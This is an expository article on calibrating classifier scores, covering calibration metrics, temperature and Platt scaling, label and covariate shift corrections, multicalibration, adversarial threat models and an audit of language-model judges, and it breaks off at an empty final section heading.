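# Calibrating classifier scores against adversarial manipulation and distribution shift

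## What a classifier's score means and how it is calibrated

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "harmless" for an email, or "diseased" or "no finding" for a chest X-ray. Most classifiers also give each class a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. The scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions scored 0.8 are correct. Calibration means adjusting the scores until they come close to that. Weather forecasters checked their forecasts this way long before machine learning existed. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by the stated chance of rain. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40 to 49% chance, slightly more often than predicted.

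Scores can lose their calibration when the data change or when somebody deliberately alters an input. Most attempts to keep them reliable either transform the scores after training or change the training itself, and many rely on hard examples, which are inputs that the model gets wrong or nearly gets wrong.

Calibration matters because people and programs act on scores. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. A mail filter uses its score to decide whether to block a message. Suppose that letting a spam message through does 1 unit of harm and blocking a harmless message does 4. If a message is spam with probability $s$, blocking it does $4(1-s)$ units of harm on average and delivering it does $s$, so the filter should block when $s$ exceeds 0.8.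 In general, the best threshold is the harm of a false positive divided by the summed harms of one false positive and one false negative. This assumes that $s$ really is a probability. If only 60% of the messages scored just above 0.8 are spam, the filter still blocks them, though blocking does 1.6 units of harm on average and delivering would do 0.6.

### From logits to scores

The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into scores by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

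$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits (4, 2, 0). Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives scores of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 after rounding. The network predicts the first class, and that class's score, 0.87, is the network's confidence.

What a user would like to read off is the posterior probability, the true chance that an input with these features belongs to the class. Softmax makes the scores positive and makes them sum to 1, which is enough to make them look like posterior probabilities and no evidence at all that they are. Guo and colleagues therefore define perfect calibration by a condition on outcomes:

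$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The condition concerns groups of predictions. A single prediction at 0.87 is right or wrong, and neither outcome refutes the number.

Confidence calibration is also a fairly weak condition, since it constrains only the top score. For example, a spam filter might give half of all messages a spam score of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, when 90% of the first half and 30% of the second are spam. The filter's confidence is always 0.8 (in "spam" for the first half and "harmless" for the second), and its accuracy is 90% on the first half and 70% on the second, which averages to 80%. It therefore meets the definition, even though both spam scores are ten points too low. Under stronger definitions, the scores for each class must match that class's frequency, or the whole vector of scores must match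 the whole distribution of classes. Silva Filho and colleagues complain that later authors have not always noticed how much weaker the confidence version is.

### Measuring miscalibration

Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so we can't check the condition at each confidence value. Instead, people usually sort predictions into bins by confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between a bin's average confidence and its accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Here is an invented case with 100 predictions and three bins.

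| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.135. Merging the first two bins gives one bin of 50 predictions with an average confidence of 0.62, and 31 of them (62%) are correct. Underconfidence in one original bin cancels overconfidence in the other, so the merged bin has no gap and the ECE drops to 0.075, even though the classifier hasn't changed. An ECE therefore means little unless the reader knows which bins were used. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, make the same objection to methods that fit scores by minimising a binned error, because many different sets of scores reach zero error under one binning with no guarantee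 of a small error under another.

The other two standard measures, the Brier score and negative log-likelihood, need no bins. For a two-class problem, the Brier score is the mean of $(s-y)^2$, where $s$ is the score of the positive class and $y$ is 1 if the input belongs to it and 0 otherwise. With more classes, one sums the squared differences over all classes for each input, so the Brier score ranges from 0 to 2, though some authors halve it. Negative log-likelihood, also called cross-entropy or log-loss, is the mean of $-\log s_y$, where $s_y$ is the score of the true class. It penalizes confident mistakes severely, and a single input whose true class has a score of zero makes the mean infinite.

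Both measures are proper, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating the true probability. For the Brier score, if the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty for stating $s$ is $q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2$. Its derivative with respect to $s$ is $2(s-q)$, which is zero at $s = q$.

ECE has no such property, and a useless classifier can score perfectly on it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) give an example in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*. Half of all inputs have a 90% chance of being positive, and the other half have a 10% chance. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all inputs are positive, but it cannot distinguish between inputs. It has a worse Brier score (0.25) than a classifier that correctly outputs 0.9 for the first half and 0.1 for the second (0.09), even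 though both have an ECE of zero.

A method can improve calibration without ranking inputs better, that is, without scoring positives above negatives or correct predictions above errors more often. It can also improve calibration without making more predictions correct, on ordinary inputs or under attack. Papers on robust calibration often report several of these gains together, but a gain of one kind is not evidence of the others.

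### The standard calibrators

A calibrator is a function that maps a trained model's logits or scores to new scores. It is fitted on a calibration set of labelled examples held out from training, because a network's scores look better on its own training data than they would on new data. Guo and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence arises because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the scores closer to 1. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on the test data got worse.

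John Platt devised Platt scaling for support vector machines, which are classifiers whose raw output is a distance from a boundary. The method replaces a logit $z$ with the score $1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$, choosing $a$ and $b$ to minimise the negative log-likelihood on the calibration set. Silva Filho and colleagues show that applying the same S-shaped curve to scores that already lie between 0 and 1 corrects underconfidence well but overconfidence poorly, and can make well-calibrated scores worse. Converting the scores back to logits first avoids this.

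Temperature scaling has one parameter, the temperature $T$, and divides every logit by it before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits (4, 2, 0) become (2, 1, 0), and the scores change from 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The confidence drops, but the predicted class stays the same because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the logits. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence instead.

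As an example of how the calibration data determine the temperature, suppose that 100 examples in the calibration set all have the logits (4, 2, 0), and that 67 belong to the first class, 24 to the second and 9 to the third. The average negative log-likelihood is 0.98 at $T = 1$ and 0.83 at $T = 2$, and the minimum is very near $T = 2$. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum as long as the calibration set contains at least one error, which makes the search easy in general. If the set contains no errors, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the procedure pushes every confidence towards 1. This is a risk when the model is accurate and the calibration set is small, and a simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

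Histogram binning sorts the calibration set into bins by score and, instead of fitting a formula, replaces every score in a bin with the frequency observed there. On the invented table above, a confidence near 0.5 would become 0.65 and one near 0.7 would become 0.60, which reverses their order. Isotonic regression prevents such reversals. It finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the calibration set, and it chooses its own bin boundaries by pooling neighbours that are out of order. Here it would pool the first two bins and give all 50 predictions 0.62, which removes the reversal but also the distinction between the two bins. Isotonic regression can also assign scores of exactly 0 or 1 at the ends, so practitioners clip its output to keep the log-likelihood finite.

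Histogram binning and isotonic regression handle one number at a time. For a problem with many classes, Guo and colleagues fit one calibrator per class and rescale the results to sum to 1, which can change the predicted class and cost accuracy. Their comparison made temperature scaling the default in deep learning. A selection of their ECE values, in per cent with 15 bins:

| Data and network | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
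|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photos, 100 classes), ResNet 110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 |
| ImageNet (photos, 1,000 classes), ResNet 152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| 20 News (articles, 20 classes), averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 3.60 | 5.52 |
| Film reviews (2 classes), TreeLSTM | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.93 | 1.65 |
| Reuters (articles, 8 classes), averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.15 |

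Fitting a single number calibrates scores better than more flexible methods do on the image tasks, and about as well on text. On Reuters, where the scores were already well calibrated, all three methods made calibration slightly worse.

That ranking comes from 2017 networks and does not hold for every kind of model. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that isotonic regression was best for four of five classifiers on a benchmark for predicting which telephone customers will leave. Temperature scaling failed there on ensembles of decision trees trained with extra weight on the rarer class, which concentrates the scores in two separate peaks. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of dozens of calibrators on tabular and image data, measures how much calibration error each one removes and how much predictive information it destroys. Only the second measurement would detect the pooled bins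 described above, and most older comparisons lack it.

### When the data change

Every calibrator discussed so far relies on the calibration set and the data in use coming from the same distribution, an assumption Guo and colleagues state explicitly. Distribution shift is any failure of that assumption. Below, $p$ is the distribution at fitting time, $q$ is the distribution in use, $x$ is the input, and $y$ is its label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) separates three cases of shift by what changes and what stays fixed.

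In covariate shift, the inputs change, $q(x) \neq p(x)$, but the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or a mail filter starts to receive longer messages. Covariate shift can break calibration because many different inputs get the same score. Suppose half the messages scored 0.8 are short and half are long, and that 90% of the short ones and 70% of the long ones are spam. If only long messages arrive after the shift, 70% of the messages scored 0.8 will be spam, instead of 80%.

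In label shift, the class frequencies change, $q(y) \neq p(y)$, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The correction is simple if the scores were calibrated and the new frequencies are known. For example, if a classifier is fitted on equal numbers of positives and negatives and then used where positives are four times as common as negatives, every input's odds of being positive quadruple, so the threshold for calling an input positive should drop from 0.5 to 0.2. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) covers a variant in which the frequencies change only within certain groups, such as when a disease spreads in one age group.

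The remaining case is a change in the relation between input and label, $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$, often called concept shift. For example, wording that used to indicate a genuine invoice now indicates a fraudulent one. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal this change, because the inputs may look the same as before.

Real shifts tend to combine several kinds of shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight image tasks in which the test data came from different hospitals, scanners, places or populations than the training data. With every calibrator, single models were best calibrated under shift when the calibration set also included photographs of textures unrelated to the task, about one for every ten ordinary images. On several tasks, adding these photographs worsened calibration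 on unshifted data. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) stayed better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch.

### When someone chooses the input

An attacker differs from all of these shifts because the attacker looks at the model first. New scanners do not seek out the images on which a network fails. Someone with access to the network can, by searching for an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that makes the output wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate the gap between chance and intent with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million such trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while an adversary can aim for it directly. The quantity of interest is then no longer an average over inputs but an average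 of worst cases:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $L$ is its loss, $D$ is a distance between inputs, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers usually can't compute the maximum exactly, so they run attacks and report the worst result they find. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is.

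A number such as "70% correct under attack" needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can do, including how large a perturbation can be and how its size is measured. For images, the usual limit is that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit matches real threats poorly but defend it as a minimum, since a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks (NIST, 2025) describes a commercial phishing detector that sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation.

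The threat model also has to specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Scores help the black-box attacker, who can see which changes to an input lower the model's confidence and keep making similar changes. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues insist that a defence must be tested against adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of that defence, because standard attacks were tuned against older defences.

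Finally, attackers differ in their goals. An attacker may want to cause any wrong prediction, force one particular class, or distort the confidence without changing the predicted class, which is a calibration attack. A malware writer, for example, has no interest in making a harmless program look malicious. Success rates for different goals measure different risks, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing them directly.

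### Four measures of a hard input

Methods that learn from hard examples disagree about what makes an input hard. Four measures recur:

- The model misclassifies the input. This requires a label and no attack.
- The input carries a perturbation, such as noise, blur or an adversarial change, and its strength sets the difficulty whatever the model then predicts.
- The input is easy to attack, meaning that a small change is enough to alter the predicted class. The smallest sufficient change is a natural scale for this, though finding it takes an attack on every input.
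- The model still classifies the input correctly under attack, but with a small confidence margin, the difference between the highest and the second-highest score.

The measures can disagree about the same input. A classifier may assign a blurred photograph to the right class by a wide margin. It may also classify a sharp photograph with a confidence of 0.99, yet switch to another class after a change that no viewer would notice. The margin also depends on the temperature. For the logits (4, 2, 0), it is 0.75 at temperature 1 and 0.42 at temperature 2, so two models' margins are comparable only if their scores are on the same scale.

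## What rescaling can and cannot repair

A calibrator that receives only the score must treat all inputs with the same score alike. If a network gives 0.9 to both an ordinary photograph and an attacked one, no function of the score can separate them, however flexible it is or however much data it is fitted to. Calibrators that also use other information about the input, such as separate ones for easy and hard inputs, can avoid this limit.

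A strictly increasing calibrator also leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. The ROC curve, the usual picture of a ranking's quality, plots the share of positives above each threshold against the share of negatives above it. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, with ties counting half. Rescaling moves the scores and the thresholds together, so the curve doesn't change. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado cover maps that are only non-decreasing, such as isotonic regression. Any rule like "flag everything above this threshold" that works on the new scores has an equivalent on the old ones. Someone with a fixed threshold of 0.8 may well make better decisions after recalibration, but could have made the same ones by moving the threshold.

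With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, because it uses all the logits. For example, the logits (2, 0, −20) and (3.2, 0, 0) give confidences of 0.88 and 0.92 at temperature 1, but 0.73 and 0.71 at temperature 2. The ranking of the two inputs reverses, although neither predicted class changes.

### Reliability and information loss

The Brier score shows how much a recalibration can gain. Let $S$ be the score of a two-class classifier, $C$ the actual frequency of positives among inputs with that score, and $Q$ the probability of a positive given everything in the input. Then

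$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{reliability}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{information loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

For the classifier described earlier that always outputs 0.5, the reliability term is 0, the information loss is 0.16 and the last term is 0.09. No function of the score can do better than outputting $C$, which removes the reliability term and leaves the other two unchanged. Reducing the information loss requires a score that keeps more of the information in the input, and reducing the last term requires better features.

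Recalibration can add to the information loss by merging scores that used to differ. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) analyzes the trade-off between this loss and calibration error for histogram binning, with equal numbers of examples in each bin. With $n$ calibration examples and $B$ bins, the paper's bound on the calibration error grows roughly as $B/n$, while its bound on the added information loss shrinks as $1/B^2$. The best number of bins therefore grows as the cube root of $n$, which gives around 10 bins for 1,000 examples, ignoring constants.

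### One score for clean and attacked inputs

Suppose a model's predictions with confidence 0.9 are correct 90% of the time on clean inputs and never on attacked ones. If 10% of the inputs with this score are attacked, the calibrated value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If half are attacked, it is 0.45. The decomposition still applies, with $Y$ now indicating whether the prediction is correct.

| Share attacked | Calibrated value | Reliability term if the score stays at 0.9 | Information loss | Irreducible | Brier score before | Brier score after perfect recalibration |
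|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.008 | 0.073 | 0.081 | 0.162 | 0.154 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.045 | 0.450 | 0.248 |

A calibrator fitted to one of the two attacked mixtures is off by 0.36 on the other, and a compromise value of 0.63 is off by 0.18 on both. The attacker sets the mixture and can change it after the calibrator is in place. Even the correct value for the current mixture does not help identify the attacked inputs. At 0.45, a rule that accepts predictions above 0.8 rejects every prediction, including those for the clean half of the inputs.

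The table lists error from mixing clean and attacked inputs as information loss, which assumes that the input contains evidence of the attack. If it doesn't, the error belongs in the irreducible column, because neither rescaling nor a better score would reduce it.

Correcting calibration in a new situation requires either labels from that situation or an assumption about what has stayed the same. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that unlabelled data alone are not enough, using a small example in which all the new inputs are identical. In one possible world a quarter of them are positive, and in another three quarters are. A procedure without labels receives the same data in both worlds and so returns the same score, which differs from the true proportion by at least 0.25 in at least one of them.

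### When only the class frequencies change

Under label shift, the inputs within each class keep their distribution. Let $p$ be the share of positives in the calibration data and $q$ their share in use. By Bayes' rule, a calibrated score $s$ satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{P(x \mid \text{positive})}{P(x \mid \text{negative})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the part that label shift leaves alone. Replacing $p$ by $q$ and solving for the new score $s'$ gives

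$$s' = \frac{\frac{q}{p}\,s}{\frac{q}{p}\,s + \frac{1-q}{1-p}\,(1-s)}$$

If a classifier calibrated on equal numbers of positives and negatives is used where 1% of inputs are positive, the odds for a score of 0.9 fall from 9 to 9 × 1/99 ≈ 0.091, and the rescaled score is 0.083. Eleven out of twelve inputs that the classifier originally scored 0.9 are therefore negative. Rescaling preserves the ranking of inputs because the formula is strictly increasing in $s$.

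The correction needs calibrated scores as input. Sun and colleagues simulated a fall in the share of positives from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 labelled examples from before the shift and 100 from after it. They measured the mean squared distance between the new scores and the ideal recalibration of the old ones. This error was 0.0034 when they calibrated on the old data and then applied the correction, 0.026 with the correction alone, and 0.019 with the old calibration alone. Fitting a calibrator to just the 100 new examples gave the largest error, 0.051. That calibrator's scores were well calibrated, but 100 examples supported only a few bins, and nearly all of the error was information loss.

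The new share of positives is not enough to determine how the scores should be corrected. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) studies this problem in credit risk, where a bank has an estimate of how many borrowers will default but no labels yet for the current ones. If the bank expects 20% to default and has two equally large groups of borrowers, scores of 0.1 and 0.3 match the total, and so do 0.05 and 0.35. Assuming label shift is one way to get a single answer. Tasche also points out that any correction based on the score alone relies on the strong assumption that the old score still carries everything the input reveals about the outcome. The attacked inputs in the earlier example violate this assumption whenever they are detectable.

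A spammer who sends ten times as much unaltered spam causes label shift, which the formula can correct given an estimate of the new share of spam. Rewriting the spam to resemble ordinary mail changes the likelihood ratio, so the formula no longer works. Labelled data can reveal this through a drop in AUC. The AUC depends only on how scores are distributed within each class, so label shift alone cannot change it beyond sampling noise.

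### When only the mix of inputs changes

Under covariate shift, the relation between input and label stays fixed and some kinds of input become more common. The remedy is importance weighting, in which each calibration example counts in proportion to how much more often inputs like it occur in use. With the weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, the loss of a calibrator $g$ on the new data equals a weighted loss on the old:

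$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell(g(S), Y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(X)\,\ell(g(S), Y)]$$

In the earlier example, half of the messages scored 0.8 were short (90% spam) and half were long (70% spam). If, in deployment, 80% of the messages with this score are long, long messages get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and short ones get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted share of spam is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.74, so the calibrator should map 0.8 to 0.74, which can be calculated without new labels.

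A common way to estimate the weights is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If its training set holds equal numbers of each, and it gives an input the probability $c$ of being new, that input's weight is $c/(1-c)$.

The identity holds only if every kind of input that occurs in use also occurs in the calibration data (the support condition). If the calibration set has no messages in some language, no reweighting can represent them. Small adversarial perturbations typically violate this condition but not the other one. A slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but the calibration set contains no photographs altered in that way. Adding some makes weighting possible for that attack, but the resulting calibration holds only for the share of attacked inputs that the weights assume. A weighted calibrator also still depends only on the score, so it can be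 right on average for clean and attacked inputs with the same score but cannot distinguish between them.

### Preparing for a range of class frequencies

Sometimes the new class frequencies are unknown but probably not too far from some reference, such as equal shares for all classes. For this case, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers Under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) proposes DROPS, which looks for the rescaling with the best worst-case performance over all class frequencies $g$ whose divergence from the reference is at most $\delta$. The worst-case performance is the average performance at the reference when $\delta = 0$, and the performance on the worst class when $\delta$ is large.

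The optimal solution multiplies each class score by $g_i/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the class's share in the original data. This is the label-shift formula again, with the worst permitted frequencies in place of known ones. DROPS finds them on a held-out labelled set by repeating three steps:

1. Adjust a penalty that keeps $g$ within the permitted distance of the reference.
2. Shift weight in $g$ towards the classes with the highest loss.
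3. Rescale the model's scores with the new $g$.

The final scores are averages over the rounds. Unlike temperature scaling, this rescaling can change the predicted class. For example, a model might give 0.7 to a class with 90% of the training examples and 0.3 to a class with 10%. If $g$ gives each class 0.5, the rescaled values before normalising are 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.39 and 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.5, so the prediction switches to the rarer class.

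Wei and colleagues trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common of the ten classes was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. DROPS raised the average accuracy per class from 69.3% to 80.2% and the accuracy on the worst class from 36.0% to 71.6%. A simpler correction, dividing by the training frequencies, reached 77.9% and 63.2%, and on CIFAR-100 its average was slightly better than that of DROPS. DROPS can reduce average accuracy when the distribution does not shift. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 44.9% to 79.4%, but average accuracy at the training frequencies fell from 95.3% to 90.7%.

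These gains are in accuracy under changed class frequencies; Wei and colleagues did not measure calibration. Scores adjusted for the worst permitted frequencies will generally be miscalibrated at the actual ones. Their error bound also includes a term for how far the original scores are from the true probabilities, so DROPS inherits the original model's miscalibration. The guarantee covers an attacker who can only choose the class frequencies within the permitted distance, but not one who alters the inputs inside a class. Bounding the effect of those alterations requires different methods.

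### Calibrating on many groups at once

Multicalibration goes beyond the score and uses the input itself. It comes from research on fairness, where the worry was that a predictor could be calibrated overall and still be systematically wrong about a minority. Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, state the condition as follows: for every function $c$ in a chosen collection,

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[c(f(x), x)\,(f(x) - y)]\right| \le \alpha$$

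If $c$ is 1 for group members whose scores are near 0.8 and 0 for everyone else, the condition forces the average score of those members to be close to the fraction of them that are positive. The groups may overlap. The fitting algorithm searches for a function $c$ on which the current predictions are off by more than the tolerance, shifts the predictions along $c$ to reduce the error, and repeats until it finds none.

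A distribution shift that changes only the mix of inputs is equivalent to reweighting the old data. If the density ratio $w$ is in the collection, then $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f - y] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,(f-y)]$, which is at most $\alpha$ in size. The predictor's average over the new population is therefore nearly right, even though nobody knew that population in advance. Kim, Kern and colleagues prove in *Universal adaptability* that such a predictor does about as well as weighting designed for the particular target, provided that the relation between input and label is unchanged. Their guarantee is for the average over the target, and calibration at each score level there requires a richer collection of functions.

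Kim and colleagues tested multicalibration on two US health surveys, predicting death within 15 years. Mortality was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target. A random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) trained on the source gave an estimate of target mortality that was off by 1.1 percentage points, and multicalibration reduced this error to 0.5. Standard weighting was off by 2.4 points, but a forest trained on data weighted for this target was off by only 0.35. For people aged 18 to 24, multicalibration reduced the error from 6.0 points to 1.8, which is still large when the true rate is 2.2%.

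The repair depends on whether the collection contains something close to the shift that occurs. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, on voting, a version built with decision trees made considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic curve. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) gives a bound on the target error that grows with the distance between the true density ratio and the available functions. In the paper's simulations of irregularly shaped shifts, tree-based corrections helped much more than constant and linear ones, which helped little. Finer groups improved calibration but could slightly worsen overall accuracy.

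In the example of attacked inputs, a multicalibrated predictor could in principle stay calibrated at every mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which a rescaled score cannot do. If the collection includes a function that picks out the attacked inputs, the predictor learns to score them 0 and the clean ones 0.9. An attacker could get around this with an attack that none of the functions pick out.

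Changes in the relation between input and label are even harder to repair. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, note that no single predictor can then be optimal for every target, because the right answer for the same input differs between targets. They let the functions depend on the label as well. If the collection contains the joint density ratio of every target considered, rescaling the resulting predictor's scores would not improve it on any of those targets. But the more shifts the collection covers, the fewer predictors meet the requirement. If the collection includes the label itself as a function, only a perfect predictor meets it, so this approach cannot realistically guard against arbitrary changes.

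### An audit of language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab tested several of these corrections on language-model judges, which state the probability that another model's answer is correct. They audited 13 judges on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarisation, and counted 1,176 transfers, each taking a calibrator fitted on one task for use on another. The main results come from 448 transfers with eight small open models. These models' unadjusted scores had a mean Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would get.

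| Calibrator | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, fitted on the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with label-shift correction | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on all other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 examples from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

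Even the best of these ends up at 0.243, barely better than always predicting 0.5. Much of the benefit of temperature scaling here may come just from moving very overconfident scores towards 0.5.

Importance weighting made no difference on the real tasks, so Afrin and Shihab checked their implementation on artificial covariate shift built from the judges' own records. There it cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the exact weights did. On the real tasks, a classifier could tell old questions from new ones almost perfectly by their words, so there was practically no overlap between them. The support condition therefore failed, at least for this way of representing the text, and the relation between input and label may also have changed. The label-shift correction also worked on artificial label shift, so its failure on the real tasks suggests that a change of task is not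 label shift.

The difference in accuracy between two tasks was a poor predictor of whether a calibrator would transfer. It correlated only weakly with the harm done by Platt scaling (0.25, with a confidence interval that includes zero), and the correlation fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical test that uses this difference to reject bad transfers. With 1,024 labels from the new task, the test caught 13% of the bad transfers, whereas 16 labels were enough to fit the best calibrator in the table.

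Rescaling had less to correct in stronger judges and could do more harm. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 examples from the new task improved it to 0.180. Each transfer was tested on only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

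Better probabilities did not always lead to better decisions. Afrin and Shihab used a rule that accepts an answer when its score is at least 0.5 and gives each abstention a penalty of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below the threshold. As a result, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

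## Fitting a calibrator to perturbed data

The corrections for label and covariate shift require some knowledge of how the new data differ from the old. People fitting a calibrator usually don't have that knowledge, and ordinary calibrators work poorly on shifted data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by distorting the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images kept the ECE low under weak distortions, but the ECE rose sharply as the distortions got stronger. Ensembles, which average the scores of several separately trained networks, did best under strong distortions, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

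Ensembles multiply the compute needed to train and run a model. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) propose a method that needs less compute. They keep the network and the calibrator but add noise to the calibration images before fitting.

### Ten levels of noise

The procedure needs a trained network and a labelled calibration set, but no data from the new situation:

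1. Measure the network's accuracy on the clean calibration set. This is the top of the range. The bottom is chance, or $1/K$ for $K$ classes.
2. Choose ten evenly spaced target accuracies from the bottom to the top.
3. For each target, add Gaussian noise to every pixel of every calibration image, and adjust the variance until the network's accuracy matches the target.
4. Pool the ten noisy copies of the calibration set, keeping the original labels.
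5. Fit an ordinary calibrator, such as temperature scaling, to the pooled set.

For a network that is 91% accurate on CIFAR-10, the targets are 10%, 19%, 28% and so on up to 91%. Their average is 50.5%, so about half the predictions in the pooled set are wrong, compared with 9% in the clean set. The ratio of wrong to right predictions strongly affects the fitted temperature, as the next section discusses.

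Tomani and colleagues use noise because there are too many possible shifts to list. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a shift could raise or lower each of them by any amount. They therefore draw the direction and size of the change at random. They also appeal to the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent effects tends towards a Gaussian distribution. Real shifts combine many changes, such as those in lighting, viewpoint and background, so Gaussian noise might approximate their total effect.

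The calibrator only receives the logits, so the noise only has to reproduce the relation between logits and accuracy that a real shift would produce. This is much easier than reproducing the shifted images themselves, which independent noise on each pixel does poorly, since it looks nothing like a rotated car, for example. Mixing ten noise levels hedges against not knowing how strong the shift will be, because a temperature fitted at one level would probably be too high for weaker shifts and too low for stronger ones.

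Some evidence favours Gaussian noise over more realistic perturbations. Tomani and colleagues found that temperature scaling on one CIFAR-10 network had a mean ECE of 0.102 when fitted to images with speckle noise, blur, spatter and changed colour saturation, compared with 0.053 when fitted to images with Gaussian noise. Part of that difference may come from how strong the perturbations were, because they had tuned the Gaussian noise levels to cover the whole range of accuracies.

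### Results on unseen perturbations

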